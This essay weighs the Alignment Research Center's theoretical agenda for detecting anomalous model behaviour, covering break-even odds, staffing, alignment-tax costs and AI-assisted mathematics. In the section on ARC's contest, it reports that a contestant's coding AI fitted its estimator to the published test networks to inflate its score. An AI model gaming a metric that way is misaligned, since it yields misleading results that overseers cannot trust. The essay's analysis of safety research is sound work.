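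Matolcsi used to compare the plan to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The mathematicians and experimenters were laying bricks in Liverpool, the conceptual researchers were paving the approach road in New York, and nobody knew what the span between them would look like. He adds that his colleagues were less pessimistic about the size of the gap.

He knows that 0% sounds overconfident, and says he is nervous about it. But he thinks the stakes are so high that any small positive number, added just to be safe, would oblige him to go back to ARC. He calls this "Pascal-mugging" himself, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward and argues that even a tiny chance of it is worth your wallet. So he stays at 0%, based on his own view of the plan.

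That is a reason to distrust a certain kind of argument, but it isn't evidence about ARC. Matolcsi may not need that reason, because high stakes also raise the value of the alternatives. If a year of work on probes or policy makes the same catastrophe slightly less likely, doubling the stakes doubles the value of that year too. Matolcsi could give the plan a 0.5% chance of working and still leave, as long as he thought his other work was more likely to help.

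The closest precedent for judging the odds is the theoretical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley non-profit. In 2014 MIRI set out a mathematical agenda on how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and handle uncertainty. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and is related to ARC's heuristic estimators. In December 2020 MIRI reported that a line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, since it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This precedent is discouraging, but it is only one case and it fits ARC loosely. MIRI kept most of its work from 2017 onwards private, so outsiders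 can't tell what failed, and the 2020 verdict wasn't about the older mathematical agenda. ARC, by contrast, publishes its conjectures, studies neural networks directly and has a numerical benchmark that can expose a bad method quickly.

### A break-even chance

Suppose full success is worth 100 units and has probability *p*. If the plan fails, it still leaves by-products worth *B*, such as better search algorithms and a precise goal for interpretability. The same people's next-best work over the same period would be worth *A*. Theory is then the better choice when

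100*p* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *A*, or equivalently *p* > (*A* − *B*) / (100 − *B*).

All the values here are illustrative. If by-products are worth 2 and the next-best work is worth 5, the break-even chance of success is 3/98, or about 3%. At Matolcsi's estimate of 0%, theory is worth 2 and the researchers should do something else. At 10% it is worth 11.8 and at 20% it is worth 21.6, so they should continue. Matolcsi agrees that odds of 10–20% would make the project clearly worth working on, and he thinks ARC's researchers would change careers if they shared his odds. The two sides therefore largely agree on how to decide, but disagree about *p*, the chance of success.

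| By-products (*B*) | Next-best work (*A*) | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 0 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 15 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 25 | 23.5% |

By-products matter little to someone who believes in the plan, but they are the only reason to support it for someone who gives it no chance. Matolcsi would welcome a by-product like the sparse autoencoder, which came out of mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind was later disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which suggests *B* should not be set very high. The value of the next-best work matters more than *B*. If that work is worth 15, nearly a sixth of the value of a complete solution, the break-even chance falls within ARC's own range.

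Full success deserves a high value because testing can't replace it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* imagines a developer who has shown by sampling that a model does something terrible on at most one input in a million. At a billion inputs a day, that would still allow a thousand terrible outputs. The visitor would want a figure more like one in 10³⁰, derived by analysing how the system can fail, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. A probe may lower the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is that low.

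The *p* in this calculation has to be the chance that the plan works, that it is ready in time and that developers are willing to use it. Matolcsi doesn't say whether the 10–20% includes the last two conditions. If it doesn't, and each has a 50% chance of being met, 10% becomes 2.5%, which is below the first break-even figure in the table.

Being able to stop early, however, lowers the chance of success needed to break even. Suppose there are no by-products and the next-best work is worth 1 a year for five years. Suppose also that, after one year of theory, a test exposes four fifths of the plans that would have failed and never rejects one that would have worked. If a plan fails, the researchers then usually lose one year instead of five, and the break-even chance drops from 5% to about 1.9%. Christiano expects that if ARC's current bet fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out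 within 6 to 12 months. That reduces the time at risk, provided ARC recognises the failure and stops.

These sums are for funding the whole team, but a funder usually decides whether to add one more person. If five people have a 10% chance of success and a sixth would raise it to 11%, the sixth adds 0.98 units. That person's next-best work is worth 1 unit (a fifth of the team's 5), so the two options are almost equal, even though the existing team should clearly carry on.

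### Who works on this, and what would they do instead?

ARC has grown slowly and has had a lot of turnover. In early 2022 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. In a 2025 job advertisement it reported four permanent team members and up to three temporary ones, and by September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers. Of the four people Shallow Review named as working on the agenda in 2025, only Victor Lecomte is on ARC's 2026 list.

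A field this small may still contain easy discoveries. ARC said its bet rests on the view that adequate algorithms for random networks probably exist, and that nobody has found them because so little research has addressed the question directly. One contestant, 504aldo, went through about 25 papers looking for methods to borrow for the contest and found none, which supports this view. The papers on networks of realistic width mostly average over all possible weights, and those that take the weights as given stop at covariances.

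These researchers have very different alternatives to working on theory. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page by MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, describes the programme's placements at ARC and gives the researchers' backgrounds. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Christiano and Hilton give up the most by working on theory, because they have already shown that they can do applied work. Wilson Wu worked on other approaches to interpretability. Lecomte came from computational complexity and Mike Winer from statistical physics, so empirical safety work would be more of a change for them.

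New recruits look more like Lecomte and Winer. MATS lists mathematical maturity as essential and basic machine-learning engineering as optional. Such people might not otherwise be building probes. Matolcsi went from ARC to the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. Others might have stayed in universities, where their next-best work could contribute almost nothing to safety.

However, coding agents are weakening this argument. A mathematician who can't write good experimental code can now direct an AI to write it, as 504aldo did in ARC's contest. This has probably raised the value of the empirical work a theorist could do instead, though nobody has measured the effect.

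### Can academics take some of the work?

If university researchers can solve the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problems without joining ARC, the agenda takes fewer people away from other safety work. In his overview for ARC, Winer describes the work on estimators as easy to divide among such researchers. One academic could extend the results to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third could take a model from condensed matter physics, each using techniques their field already has.

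There is some evidence that this works. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of a two-week visit, during which ARC offered small projects suited to a background in statistical physics. The physicist found them "astonishingly concrete", much like combinatorics problems in an academic laboratory, and hoped to keep working on them afterwards. Visiting researchers usually stay for ten weeks, so ARC can try people out without a long commitment.

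ARC's 2026 contest reached many more people. Its two paid phases offered a total of $150,000 in prizes, probably less than the cost of one researcher for a year, and the public leaderboard for the second phase listed 139 entries by September. Some entrants proved theorems. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one showed that for an idealised version of the task, no fixed set of 66,048 test inputs with non-negative weights can do more than 0.03% better than a set that contestants were already using. That is a real result, but it is about choosing inputs to sample, the kind of method ARC wants to replace. Outsiders try to raise their scores, so ARC gets the work it wants from them only where the score measures it.

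ARC can't yet hand over the later parts of the plan. Winer says the questions about real-world data need too much background, though he thinks some could be separated with effort. Deciding what a model should be aligned to is even harder to delegate, because it requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment in general, and Winer says few people have both.

### What would a developer have to pay?

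Even a working method helps only if developers use it. The Alignment Research Center accepts that finding an explanation may take as long as training the network, which it calls an "alignment tax" of 100%.

If the compute behind leading models quadruples each year, a developer that spends half its budget on explaining its models will train models about six months behind its rivals'. If explaining a model takes nine times as long as training it, the delay grows to about 20 months. These figures are illustrative, but developers would find either delay much harder to accept than the 1% that Anthropic's probe-based system adds to the cost of running a model. A law that imposed the same requirement on every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the expense.

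Explaining models that already exist would cost more, because ARC would have missed their training. Matolcsi thinks ARC accepts that this could be fatal to the plan. A developer that had kept its data, code and random seed could presumably repeat the original run, but it would pay for the training twice, as well as for the explanation. Outsiders usually have only the finished weights of an open-weight model, so they couldn't repeat the run.

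A regulator might also want to check an explanation without trusting the developer who produced it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered a version of its principle that would allow this, but says the estimator might then need extra time in proportion to the number of weights, a factor of many billions for a large model. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to spare that much computing time.

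### A closing window

Theoretical work can finish too late to matter, either because dangerous systems are already in use or because somebody has solved the problem another way. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one of these happens. A method that takes five years then has about a 33% chance of arriving in time, and one that takes ten years has about an 11% chance. If the five-year method has a 10% chance of working, the chance that it both works and arrives in time is about 3.3%. That is just above the first break-even figure, and it doesn't account for developers who refuse to use the method.

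AI may also speed up the theoretical work. If it halves the time needed to two and a half years, the chance of finishing in time rises to 57%. But if the same progress also halves the time available, the chance falls back to 33%. AI progress therefore helps this agenda only if it speeds up ARC's work more than it brings forward the danger.

AI systems have improved greatly at mathematics. In May, Kearns and Roth (2026) reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools could write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. That month an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). In July, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical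 Idea*.

Two larger results followed. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof was machine-checked. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

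The Riemann hypothesis even appears in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own examples. Winer's overview for ARC estimates what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. His mechanistic estimate labels those numbers +1 and the rest −1, then treats the labels as unrelated coin flips. He wrote that this independence was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis gives something weaker, that the +1s and −1s cancel almost as thoroughly as coin flips would, but his example needs no more than that. The November work helps less with another ARC example, Chebyshev's bias, which is the tendency of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 to slightly outnumber those that leave 1. The usual proof of this bias needs a generalised form of the hypothesis and a further assumption. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude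 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the November work also proved the generalised form, but not the further assumption.

Neither case brings ARC closer to a detector, because mathematicians already believed both heuristic arguments, and ARC needs a program that can find such arguments inside a network. AI mathematics will help mainly with problems that ARC can state precisely.

### What can ARC hand to an AI?

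Estimating the outputs of random networks is the part most ready to work on, because a computer can score every attempt. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it was excited that it could now make progress on some core problems by steadily improving a well-defined number, and that it wanted to be ready to use language models for this as they got better. 504aldo, with Claude writing the code, reduced the score of ARC's example algorithm by a factor of about 73.

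A clear score also encourages cheating. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and found that the AI had fitted its estimator to the published test networks. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that two leading entries had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and that both disappeared when the organisers rescored the first phase. ARC may learn little even from an honest winner. It admitted in its announcement that it might not be able to draw general lessons from strong entries written mostly by AI, and it needs that understanding for the next step.

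AI is also well suited to working on proofs and counterexamples. In 2025 ARC was still expanding a sketch of a proof for random networks into a full one, which is the kind of work Kearns and Roth describe AI doing. ARC also looks for cases that would break each of its proposals. MATS lists finding such counterexamples among its projects, and an OpenAI model has already refuted one of ARC's conjectures about beating sampling. The computational no-coincidence conjecture has an exact statement, so an AI could try to refute it now. A refutation would be bad for the plan, but it could save years of work on a false assumption.

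The matching sampling principle is less ready to give to an AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could pose a very general version, in which one estimator must handle any computer program that stops within a million steps. ARC shows that solving this case would solve the principle for every type of network. But the statement requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word that is still undefined, and without that requirement an AI could answer with random sampling.

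Trained networks pose a similar problem. When readers asked for a contest on them, ARC replied that entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a program that estimates a network's average output from its weights. A mechanistic method would struggle to beat this program, even if the program explained nothing about how the network works. ARC said it might still consider such a contest.

Anomaly detection is the least ready, since nobody has turned it into a conjecture that a person or an AI could try to prove or disprove. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, the scarcest skill at ARC may soon be stating the right problem. MATS already prefers applicants who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. For anomaly detection, somebody has to define exactly what it means for an output to look good for the wrong reason, and ARC has mostly set that question aside.
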